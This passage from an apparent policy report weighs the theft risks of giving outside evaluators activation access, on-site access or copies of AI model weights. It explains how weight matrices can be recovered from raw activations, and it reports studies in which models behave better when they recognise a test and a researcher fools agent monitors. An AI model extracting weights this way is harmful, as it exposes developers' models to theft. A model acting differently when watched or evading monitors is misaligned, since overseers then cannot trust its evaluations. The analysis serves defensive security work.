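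Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds a newer reason, which is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

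That experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning but not access to its activations. The case for access to activations rests on Anthropic's work with its Mythos Preview model, which used two methods unavailable to an evaluator who sees only text. Anthropic searched the activations for signs that the model took its situation for a test, and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for stated awareness. When it suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

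Apollo Research therefore wants developers to give outside evaluators access to activations by default wherever a model could plausibly be aware that it is being tested, along with any tools the developers use to suppress that awareness. Apollo has an interest in wider access because it evaluates models for the leading developers, but the figures on activations come from a developer's own tests. Apollo considers this access compatible with security and suggests protected, isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to others.

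### One experiment on a hosted model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, already gives researchers remote access to model internals. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the service and NNsight, the free software that sends experiments to it. They built it because few researchers can run large models themselves. Of the interpretability papers they surveyed from February 2023 onwards, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

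In one of their examples, the researcher gives a Llama 3.1 model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three numbers in its seventeenth layer to 10. The model then reverses the meaning of its answer, for instance by producing "lie" where it would have produced "truth". In the 2024 design, a remote experiment like this runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes a short program on their own computer, which holds a plan of the model's parts but no weights.
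2. NNsight turns the program into a graph, which lists the operations to perform and the points in the model where they read or overwrite values.
3. NDIF receives the graph and passes it to the machines that hold the model. If the model is very large, each machine has only a slice of the weights but receives the whole graph.
4. The machines run the model and carry out the researcher's operations along the way, so that later layers compute with the altered numbers.
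5. One machine gathers the values that the researcher marked for saving, and the researcher's computer downloads them.

The researcher decides what to save, which may be a single word or the activations of every layer.

NNsight has since moved from graphs to ordinary code. After an update by Fiotto-Kaufman (2026), a request carries the researcher's functions as Python source code, so that it works between computers with different versions of Python. Researchers can also send their own modules. This is convenient but makes requests harder to check. A server can compare each operation in a graph with an approved list, but there are many ways to disguise what a program does. The requests also use a variant of pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as a computer opens the file. A developer with secret weights would have to isolate each request before opening it.

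NDIF's safeguards protect users from each other's changes to the model. Each experiment changes the model only for its own run, and users work with a copy of the parameters. These safeguards don't prevent theft, because a thief who can read the copy has the weights. This is not a problem for NDIF now because it hosts only open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say they designed the system with commercial secrecy in mind and that companies could adopt it for closed models. Tlaie and Farrell cite NDIF as evidence that the technology for secure outside evaluation exists. But NDIF has never had to keep weights secret, so there is little evidence of how well it would do so.

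A developer that wants to support flexible experiments has to either send activations to researchers or run researchers' code alongside the model. Petals, a network of volunteers' computers, sends activations in the middle of a run to the researcher's own machine, where the researcher's code edits them and sends them back. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, lets researchers run arbitrary code alongside a model. It gives each researcher a separate copy of the model because sharing one would be unsafe.

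### How activations reveal the weights

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear maps, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For example, if a map with two inputs and one output gives 5 for the inputs 1 and 1, and 7 for the inputs 1 and 2, its weights must be 3 and 2. The same method recovers the weights of larger maps but needs more observations.

A map with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has a matrix **W** of 100 million weights. At each token position it turns a list of inputs, x, into a list of outputs, y = **W**x, which gives a thief 10,000 equations. Ten thousand positions with independent inputs give 100 million equations, as many as there are unknowns. If the thief puts the input lists side by side in a matrix **X** and the output lists in a matrix **Y**, the solution is

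**W** = **YX**⁻¹

At two bytes per number, **X** and **Y** take up 200 megabytes each, or 400 megabytes in total. The same 10,000 tokens returned as text would take up about 20 kilobytes. A one-terabyte model might consist of 10,000 such maps. The thief could use the same 10,000 tokens for every map, and recording **X** and **Y** for all of them would produce 4 terabytes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran one of their tests over a network that carried about 60 megabytes a second. At that speed, the download would take less than 19 hours.

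Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer only with its columns mixed together, because they could not see the hidden state that went into it. A researcher who can see both the hidden state and the scores can recover the layer exactly, apart from rounding.

A researcher who can overwrite activations doesn't need to solve equations. If they set a map's first input to 1 and the others to 0, the output is the first column of **W**. Repeating this for each of the map's 10,000 inputs gives the whole matrix. The current version of NNsight also lets users apply one part of a model to values from elsewhere, which can serve the same purpose. A researcher with access to gradients can recover **W** row by row, because the gradient of one output with respect to the map's inputs is one row of **W**.

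Recovery is harder if the interface shows less. Between its linear maps, a model applies nonlinear functions, and its attention mechanism combines information from different tokens. A researcher who sees only what passes from one layer to the next gets the combined effect of several maps and nonlinear steps, so the simple solution fails. A thief could still train a substitute for each layer on its inputs and outputs, a form of distillation with far more detailed examples than text provides. But if the interface shows the input and output of every linear map, as NNsight can, the nonlinear steps don't interfere with the simple solution.

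Partial access also limits the loss. A thief who sees the inputs and outputs of a single map can recover only that map, which is one ten-thousandth of the example model. The inputs may also not be independent. GPT-2 Small, for example, effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions. The thief then cannot tell how the map treats the unused directions, but those directions matter little to the model. Rounding adds errors, which a thief can reduce by recording more positions than necessary and calculating the best fit.

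Published tests fall well short of recovering a complete modern model, and nobody appears to have reported recovering a whole commercial language model from its activations. Besides the work of Carlini and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues cite a 2018 study on recovering a network's internal parameters and a 2021 study on recovering weights. The lack of a reported success is only mildly reassuring, because very few outsiders have had the necessary access, and recovering a linear map takes only ordinary linear algebra when its inputs and outputs are both visible.

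A probe that stays on the server reveals much less. It multiplies each list of activations by 10,000 numbers of its own and returns one score per token position. For 10,000 positions, the scores take up about 20 kilobytes, the same as the text. The example map's weights take up 100 megabytes at one byte each, so a thief would need at least 5,000 such runs to recover that one map, and 50 million to recover the model. The small output is what protects the weights, since a thief could write a probe that copies out one activation at a time. The developer therefore also has to limit the number of runs.

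### RAND's rule on permitted interfaces

RAND's SL3 benchmark deals with this problem directly. Nobody may have direct read access to any copy of the weights, including authorised staff, and every interface to them must meet at least one condition that the security team has approved. RAND suggests three:

- The interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as difficult to misuse for extracting the full weights.
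- Users may run any code they like, but in an environment that strictly limits the total amount of data that comes out.
- Users work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring storage devices in or out.

Under the benchmark, code with access to the weights should also offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside software as possible. RAND notes that popular interpretability software meets none of the three conditions, because it gives users full access to the weights.

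A reviewer has to consider what a function can reveal over many calls, as with the loss function that returns one weight per call. An interface can leak weights in the same way if it applies one of the model's maps to inputs the user chooses, or if it returns a map's inputs and outputs without limit. An approved list of mathematical operations may stop a request from breaking into the server, but it doesn't prevent this kind of leak, since any such list includes multiplication.

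An output limit slows a thief but also rules out some research. RAND's example quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month is enough for the activations of 50,000 token positions at a single point in the model. With that, a thief could recover two maps a month out of 10,000. But the quota is too small for an honest researcher who wants to export activations to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into recognisable features. Tlaie and Farrell consider this one of the most promising interpretability techniques. The activations for 100 million token positions would take up 2 terabytes, twice the size of the model. The researcher could train the autoencoder on the developer's servers instead, but their code would then run close to the weights, with all the risks of a research training program.

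Monitoring is also difficult. SL3 requires automatic alarms for unusual traffic, including large amounts of output that people can't read as text, and raw activations fit that description. Exempting researchers from the alarm would break RAND's rule against interfaces that bypass monitoring. A better solution would be to log which values each account reads and stop any account that reads both the inputs and outputs of one map after another. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails for evaluators who handle sensitive information, and the same records would help here.

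### What leaks besides the weights

An interface can protect a model's weights and still reveal its architecture. NNsight users have to download a version of the model that has no weights but contains the names, order and sizes of its parts. For a closed model, this file would disclose much of the architecture before any experiment ran, and it would be small enough to pass under any output limit. Knowing the architecture would also help a thief run the stolen model.

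Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study the loss of "algorithmic insights", their term for the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that acquired a year's progress in methods could get about three times as much out of the same computers.

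The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to RAND's five attacker classes, and a developer adds them to suitable protection for the weights. ISL1 and ISL2 largely consist of good practice that most leading developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, programmes against insider threats and divided networks. ISL4 and ISL5 include shielded facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. The central principle is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only what their work requires.

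Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated the ones that rely on people as highly feasible for all five attacker classes, including amateurs. Limits on the interface can't stop a researcher who has seen an unusual attention mechanism from mentioning it at a conference.

To compartmentalise its methods, the developer can number the layers instead of giving them descriptive names, and show researchers only the layers they need. Some facts will still leak, such as the model's width, which the length of an activation list reveals. But width may not be much of a secret, since Carlini and colleagues found the widths of commercial models through their public interfaces. A developer that aims for SL3 for its weights but only ISL2 for its methods could reasonably accept the remaining exposure. At ISL4, it would probably have to vet and restrict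 the researchers much as it does its own staff.

### Whether the risk is manageable

Charnock and colleagues call white-box access the riskiest kind but think a controlled interface can make it manageable. Tlaie and Farrell reach a similar conclusion about deeper-than-black-box access in general, though the two papers are not independent because Tlaie co-wrote both. Tlaie and Farrell include a level called "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy the parameters. Hurel and colleagues, however, rate reading a model's internals HIGH for theft.

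The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different interfaces in mind. The HIGH rating is based on direct copying of the weights. It would also be right for an interface that returns unlimited raw activations, since a thief could use them to calculate the weights even if the weight files stayed on the server. It is too severe for a probe that returns one score per token. De facto white-box access, however, is too permissive, because an evaluator who can run any process can run one that reads out the maps. To prevent the evaluator from copying the parameters, the interface must also limit what it returns.

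Tlaie and Farrell propose such limits, including restrictions on query types, bandwidth caps and random noise in the results. Noise makes recovery less accurate, but a thief can average out the noise by repeating a measurement, unless the server adds the same noise each time.

They also sort the threats to remote evaluation by RAND's attacker classes. They assign opportunistic attempts to reverse-engineer parts of a model through an evaluation interface to OC1 (amateurs), and more advanced reverse engineering to OC4. These are example scenarios, with no probabilities or expert survey behind them. For raw activations, though, OC1 seems more accurate than RAND's score for model extraction, which gives amateurs at most a 20 per cent chance. RAND's experts were judging how well attackers could recover weights from a model's answers, which is much harder than recovering them from activations.

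### Where each interface becomes the weakest point

RAND does not grade these interfaces individually. Applying its rules to them gives the following result:

| Interface | Under RAND's SL3 rule | Level at which it is likely to be the weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited raw activations or gradients | Fails all three conditions | SL2, and possibly SL1 |
| Fixed menu of measurements, such as probes and ablations | Complies if the security team certifies every item | None up to SL3, if the developer limits the number of runs |
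| Researchers' code, reviewed before it runs | Complies if the review also covers repeated use | SL3, if the reviewers miss a leak |
| Arbitrary code with an output limit | Complies, for at most 100 people | SL3, if the code can break out or get round the limit |

Unlimited raw activations are dangerous so early because they shorten the attack. A thief with an ordinary query account still has to extract the model, which almost nobody can do. A thief with an account for raw activations needs only a large disk and some linear algebra to get the weights. The chance of losing the weights is therefore close to the chance of losing the account, and even an amateur has a fair chance of stealing such an account.

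At SL1, many employees' accounts may be as useful to a thief as an outside researcher's. At SL2, however, anyone who works with the weights has to use a hardware security key and connect through the internal network or a virtual private network. NDIF's users log in with an API key, which works from anywhere. If a developer did the same for a closed model, it would protect outside researchers' accounts less well than employees' accounts, even though a thief could reach the weights through either.

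A fixed menu of operations is the safest choice at SL3. The developer could still offer to run a researcher's probe, switch off chosen parts of the model, or suppress test awareness with its own tools, as Apollo asks. A study that needs a new kind of measurement has to wait for the security team to certify it. That may take much of a 20-day evaluation, so developers should agree on the menu with evaluators before the evaluation starts.

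Arbitrary code raises the same concerns as research code for fine-tuning. The SL4 benchmark nearly rules it out, because all outside connections must pass through specialised hardware that supports only simple requests for inference (running the model) and, if necessary, training. A fixed menu might still be allowed if the developer can build it into that hardware as a form of inference.

At SL5, RAND expects interpretability research that needs direct access to the weights to happen on a completely isolated network. It allows outside connections to that network only for production-critical uses, and everyone else has to work there in person. RAND's alternative for SL5 is a tamper-proof device that holds the weights and supports only inference and fine-tuning. RAND lists preventing extraction through gradients as an unsolved problem. An outside researcher who wants to read activations would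 therefore have to travel to the developer's premises.

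## Researchers working on the developer's premises

A visiting researcher works in the developer's offices, on a computer that the developer owns and can inspect. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the researcher's own laptop never connects to the developer's network. A thief can't find the researcher's API key in a public code repository or reach the model by infecting a computer at the researcher's home. However, the developer is admitting someone whose employer, funding and next job are outside the company.

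A researcher on the developer's premises could hardly steal a model without electronics. Copying out a terabyte by hand at 10,000 characters a day would take about 270,000 years. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and at 100 megabytes a second it would fill up in under three hours. RAND's SL3 option of an isolated network in a room without storage devices relies on this difference. RAND calls the approach promising for the most flexible research, but also expensive and hard to scale, and warns that keeping all digital technology out of a room may become harder over time.

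Visitors can remember research methods after they leave, so on-site work protects weights much better than it protects the knowledge of how to train them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators follow a model's development from training to deployment with almost the same access as employees. METR, whose staff helped investigate OpenAI's July incident, had already tried something similar. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors.

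In October, Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues, and compares the researchers to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer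 data and model architectures.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and covered how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories above. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed the redactions at confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence.

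The people who write a report still know the secrets redacted from it. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. A developer like Anthropic may be more likely to lose knowledge this way than to have its weights stolen.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more limited agreement with OpenAI, under which six Apollo employees will work within the company for four months with "scoped rules of access". They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this and OpenAI's agreements with three other assessors, but argues that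 they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for broader access, equivalent to an employee's, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Narrower access protects the weights better, however, because a bribed visitor can hand over only what their account can open.

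Even researchers with employee-like access don't necessarily have access to the weights. At a developer with SL3 security, most employees can't reach them either, and the rest have to use an interface that makes copying difficult. How much an embedded evaluator adds to the risk of theft depends on which employees' access they share. A risk assessor who reads documents and queries models is far less useful to a thief than an engineer who maintains the weight servers.

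### Attacks that a visit makes possible

RAND's experts scored the attacks most relevant to visitors as follows. The last column is an inference, because RAND did not score researchers separately.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First level of concern | Could it work through a remote researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | SL1 | No |
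| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | SL3 | No |
| Physical access to devices elsewhere, such as in homes and hotels | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | SL3 | Yes |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 | Yes |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 | Yes |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 | Yes |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 | Yes |
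| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 | Yes |

An attacker who plants a portable device usually leaves a USB stick where an employee will find it and plug it in. In 2008, a USB device found in a car park at a base in the Middle East infected US Department of Defense computers with malware, which led to the creation of US Cyber Command. The equipment is cheap. RAND cites an $80 USB drive that types commands as if it were a keyboard and a $180 cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control.

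A visiting researcher can leave a device on a colleague's desk or swap a charging cable in a meeting room, whereas a stranger has to hope that somebody picks the device up. The scores are therefore probably too low for a visitor. RAND first explicitly prohibits plugging in unknown devices at SL2, as part of staff training. At SL3, software blocks USB devices that the developer has not approved, and guards search the premises for unauthorised equipment about once a month. A visitor who planted a device just after a search would have weeks before the next one.

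Direct physical access includes entry by people with a good reason to be in the room, such as cleaners and maintenance workers. Encrypting the data doesn't fully protect it, because an intruder can install a keystroke recorder and wait for an authorised user to log in. RAND cites a press report that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that hit Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the Natanz facility. An invited researcher can enter without such a scheme, and so avoids the difficulty and danger that probably explain the score of 1 for amateurs and lone professionals.

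Under the SL3 benchmark, anyone walking from a public space to the servers in the data centre has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and a desk in the research department doesn't get a visitor through any of them. A malicious visitor could attack employees' computers and the office network, but would then have to take many of the same steps as an agent that has broken out of its sandbox.

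Letting a visitor take a company laptop home weakens the protection of on-site work, because a thief could steal it from a hotel room or tamper with it at an airport. RAND's experts considered this easier for state agencies than reaching a machine on the premises. To get the full benefit of on-site work, a developer has to keep the laptop in the building.

### Attacks on the researcher's loyalty

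Attackers can bribe or extort anyone with useful access. A researcher is no harder to bribe in the office than when working remotely, but can do more for the briber there. A remote researcher behind a narrow interface can only send the requests that the interface permits, while one in the building can also plant a device, listen to conversations, and find out which employees have access to the weights and which of them are unhappy.

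The researcher may not realise that they are helping a thief. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they are and invent a purpose that suits the target's beliefs. For example, they might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a scheme that supposedly slows it down, and that story could work well on a safety evaluator. Recruiters also make contact at professional conferences and through attractive academic proposals, which evaluators have good reason to consider. Extortion can start with a request to copy one unimportant file, followed by a threat to report the person who did it.

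In candidate placement, the attacker trains an agent and helps them become a strong applicant for a sensitive job. States can do this before they have chosen a target, since many organisations look for similar people. Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's biological research institute, passed weapons research to the Soviet Union. An evaluation organisation offers such an agent another way in, because the developer doesn't control the organisation's hiring. One successful placement could also give the agent access to several developers. METR has a team at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz also discusses METR as one of OpenAI's assessors.

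RAND uses "organisationally approved access" to mean an attack in which some or all of the organisation's leaders knowingly cooperate with the attacker, often in secret and for money. The term does not cover embedded evaluators whom a developer openly invites to check its safety claims, so RAND's scores for this attack don't measure the danger of ordinary research visits. They would apply if dishonest executives used a research programme as cover for letting a thief in.

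Organisational leverage is closer to the risk of a badly chosen research partner. An attacker gains influence over the developer, perhaps through an innocent-looking investment or grant, and uses it to obtain access. In RAND's example, an investor promotes a collaboration with another institution, which then receives legitimate access. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore requires thorough vetting of investors and others with influence. A developer could apply the same checks to the people who fund its evaluators.

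### Why SL3 is the turning point

The scores for bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3, and at SL3 the developer has to assume that an attacker may already be an insider or have an insider's access. That assumption covers visiting researchers, even though another organisation employs them.

The benchmarks change accordingly. RAND wrote most of these measures for employees, so the right-hand column is again an inference.

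| Level | What the benchmark asks | What this means for a visiting researcher |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Restricted and logged visits, cameras and guards, a separate guest network | The developer knows who came but not whom they might be working for |
| SL3 | An insider-threat programme, with background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access | The developer or the evaluator's employer has to screen the visitor to the same standard |
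| SL4 | A ban on unauthorised devices, a stricter insider-threat programme, and no third-party access to the weights or the machines that hold them | The visitor leaves their phone outside and works only in the offices |
| SL5 | Armed guards, frequent inspection of devices, and supervised access for everyone | Nobody works with the weights alone, not even a trusted employee |

Screening suits permanent staff better than visitors. A four-month visit like Apollo's ends before the first six-monthly check is due, so the developer has to rely on the screening done before arrival. The SL3 programme also trains employees to report suspicious behaviour, and RAND cites a US Department of Defense study in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases that ended in conviction. Colleagues who have known a visitor for only a few weeks can't easily tell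 when that person's behaviour changes. An evaluator's job also involves asking probing questions about other teams' work, which might deserve a report if an ordinary employee asked them.

Other industries manage outside inspectors with measures that don't depend on knowing them well. Charnock and colleagues list on-site rooms for reading documents, escorts, personnel screening, accounts that deactivate automatically, and a ban on wireless connections from devices the company doesn't own. A reading room would suit an evaluator who needs to see a training report, but not one who needs to watch how the developer runs its agents from day to day. The developer could give embedded evaluators ordinary office access and keep the most sensitive documents in the reading room.

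### The SL4 rule on third parties

At SL4, RAND calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the "protected setup", meaning the separately secured hardware that holds them, whether one device or a whole data centre. The same entry requires clear instructions for employees on reporting suspected illegitimate access, if necessary to an outside authority such as the FBI when a senior company official is involved. The entry is therefore partly a defence against leaders who sell access.

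The rule is better read as a ban on outsiders handling the weights or entering the protected setup than as a ban on all outside use of the model, because the SL4 benchmark also describes how to answer outside requests safely. On that reading, an embedded evaluator may still work in the offices, interview staff, read documents and query the model through the permitted interface, but may not run their own code next to the weights, which a trusted outsider could do at SL3.

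Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and it counts financial and operational ties among the threats to their independence. A developer that put an evaluator on its payroll to avoid the rule could therefore make the evaluation less credible. An evaluator independent enough to be credible is almost certainly a third party for security purposes.

The SL4 ban also applies at SL5, since each benchmark includes the ones below it. Outside interpretability researchers who need direct access to the weights would have to work in person on the isolated network at SL5, but the ban keeps them off it even when they are on site. The most natural solution is for two employees to run the experiment while the researcher waits outside for the results.

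Several people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. Two months of exports at that limit would total a tenth of a one-terabyte model's weights, which by RAND's cautious estimate could be enough for a thief. The reviewers therefore matter more than the limit, and they would have to understand the experiment well enough to recognise stolen weights among its results.

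At SL5, people who handle sensitive material also get physical protection and counterintelligence support, to make them harder to threaten. If outside researchers saw such material, the developer would have to protect another organisation's staff, perhaps even after they have gone home.

### How many people may reach the weights

RAND's experts disagreed about whether a developer has to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens. RAND eases the dispute by restricting what each person can do, so that more people can work with the weights without being able to copy them. Besides the SL3 limits of 100 people for arbitrary code and 50 for the isolated network, RAND allows only 20 people to make copies. Six visiting researchers would take up 6 per cent of the arbitrary-code limit or 12 per cent of the isolated-network limit.

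A rough calculation shows how much the size of the staff matters. Suppose each employee with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping a thief in a given year. Suppose also that people act independently, that one helper is enough, and that six visitors stay all year with the same access as the employees. The chance of at least one helper is then:

| Employees with access | No visitors | Six visitors, each as reliable as an employee | Six visitors, each five times as likely to help a thief |
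|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.0% | 33.4% | 35.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 4.9% |

The developer with 400 authorised employees reduces its risk only a little by refusing the visitors, even if it distrusts them. It would reduce the risk far more by restricting its own staff's access. For the developer with 20, the less reliable visitors more than double the risk. An expert therefore has good reason to worry about six evaluators if the goal is to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, but little reason to single the evaluators out if hundreds of authorised employees are acceptable.

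The probabilities are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Six colleagues share an employer and probably the same funders, so pressure on their organisation could affect all of them at once. But a four-month visit gives a recruiter only a third of the year, and colleagues who work side by side may notice if one starts behaving oddly.

At SL1 and SL2, stolen accounts and outdated software are likely to remain easier routes to the weights than a visitor, unless the developer lets visitors plug in their own equipment. At SL3, visitors become the weakest point if the developer gives them the same access as employees without the same screening. A developer that follows the SL4 rule has removed visitors' direct route to the weights, but a state agency could still recruit a visitor to plant a device in the office or identify employees worth approaching. RAND's experts gave such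 an agency a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success against an average company with either a planted device or a bribe. SL4 security should lower those odds, though nobody has estimated by how much.

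## Handing a copy of the weights to outside researchers

In a weight transfer, the developer sends researchers the weight files, and they run the model on their own computers. They can then read, change and retrain it without asking anyone. The developer's query limits, monitoring and output caps no longer apply, because they work only on its own servers. A thief who breaks into the researchers' computers can copy the weight files without having to extract or reconstruct them.

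### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta let approved applicants download the weights, while OpenAI and Google kept those of their comparable models private. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) describes the intended recipients as researchers, government officials and members of civil society.

Meta kept control of the files for about a week. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted a link to them on the forum 4chan on 3 March. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the link led to the entire package. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with each other. No central server holds the file, so it stays available as long as anyone keeps sharing it.

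The uploader used the name "llamanon", which doesn't show whether an approved researcher leaked the files or somebody else got hold of them. 4chan may not have been the only source, since the developer shawwn told The Verge on 6 March that he had downloaded the models from Facebook, which Meta owns.

Meta controlled the files mainly by deciding who could download them. Once somebody had them, Meta had no account to suspend and no traffic to watch. The files were also easy to pass on. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes, which an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in under three hours.

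US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June about the LLaMA leak. They called the protections "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or its own sandbox. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Critics in the article saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

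The number of recipients matters because a single leak is enough to expose the weights. If 1,000 people receive them and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Careful vetting can lower the chance per person, but a developer that approves hundreds of applicants can't vet them the way it vets staff who handle weights.

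Hurel and colleagues blame the LLaMA leak on human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection. That may be a fair account of Meta's part, but whoever posted the link did so deliberately. Meta could not withdraw the leaked weights, whereas Stanford could take down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, when it gave wrong and troubling answers soon after release.

### Why the weakest holder sets the level

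A copy of the weights is only as secure as the organisation that holds it. If a developer at SL4 sends its weights to a laboratory at SL2, that copy has SL2 protection, however good the developer's own defences are. RAND doesn't discuss research partners in these terms, but it says of copies in general that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

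Suppose a criminal group tries to steal the weights from both the developer and the laboratory, with a 2 per cent chance of succeeding against the developer in a given year and a 30 per cent chance against the laboratory. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98 × 0.70, or 31.4 per cent. Halving the developer's risk to 1 per cent would reduce the total only to 30.7 per cent, while halving the laboratory's to 15 per cent would reduce it to 16.7 per cent. The developer would therefore do better to spend its money on the laboratory's security, or not to send the weights.

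Outside laboratories add risk even if they match the developer's security level. If ten laboratories as secure as the developer each hold a copy, a group trying to steal the weights has eleven targets. With a 2 per cent chance of success at each, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 20 per cent.

### The two attack vectors

Two of RAND's attack vectors come closest to describing a transferred copy:

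| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |

RAND uses "additional copies" to mean copies of the weights that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't protected properly, such as backups, files left over from training and a researcher's supposedly temporary copy. In one of its examples, a thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel.

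A developer knows about the copy it sends to a laboratory but can't secure the laboratory's computers, and the laboratory may make further copies that the developer never hears about. The scores for the weaker attackers are probably too low here, because they allow for the possibility that the target has no carelessly stored copy. After a transfer the copy certainly exists, and a thief may learn where to look from the laboratory's publications.

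The second vector is outside firms that hold an organisation's data or can reach its systems. Attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that affected tens of millions of background-check records. RAND notes that a break-in at a vendor can expose an organisation's data even if the two networks are completely separate.

Most vendors need only part of a client's data, and a thief who breaks into one may still need several more steps to reach the weights. A research partner with a full copy has everything the thief wants. The score of 2 for criminal groups therefore also looks low, unless the partner protects its copy better than an average company would.

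### What the recipient would need

RAND wrote its benchmarks for developers. If the weakest holder sets the level, though, a recipient has to meet them too. These are the most relevant requirements:

| Level | Storage of the weights | Security staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly with a standard cloud provider, with encryption and a log of who opens the files | One person may be enough |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops, with the encryption keys in a dedicated management system | A qualified team on call day and night, which may be external |
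| SL3 | In a few centrally managed places, on machines that run nothing less secure | At least 24 people or 5 per cent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | On physically separate machines, with hardware limits on output | About 100 people |

A well-run university laboratory could probably meet the storage rules for SL2. The benchmark lets researchers copy the weights to other servers without recording each copy, as long as every copy meets the same rules. The organisation must either block copies that break the rules or search its network for them regularly.

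Most laboratories cannot meet SL3 because of its security staffing requirement alone. A group of 30 researchers would need almost as many security specialists. A university with 10,000 employees would need 500 if the whole university were the recipient.

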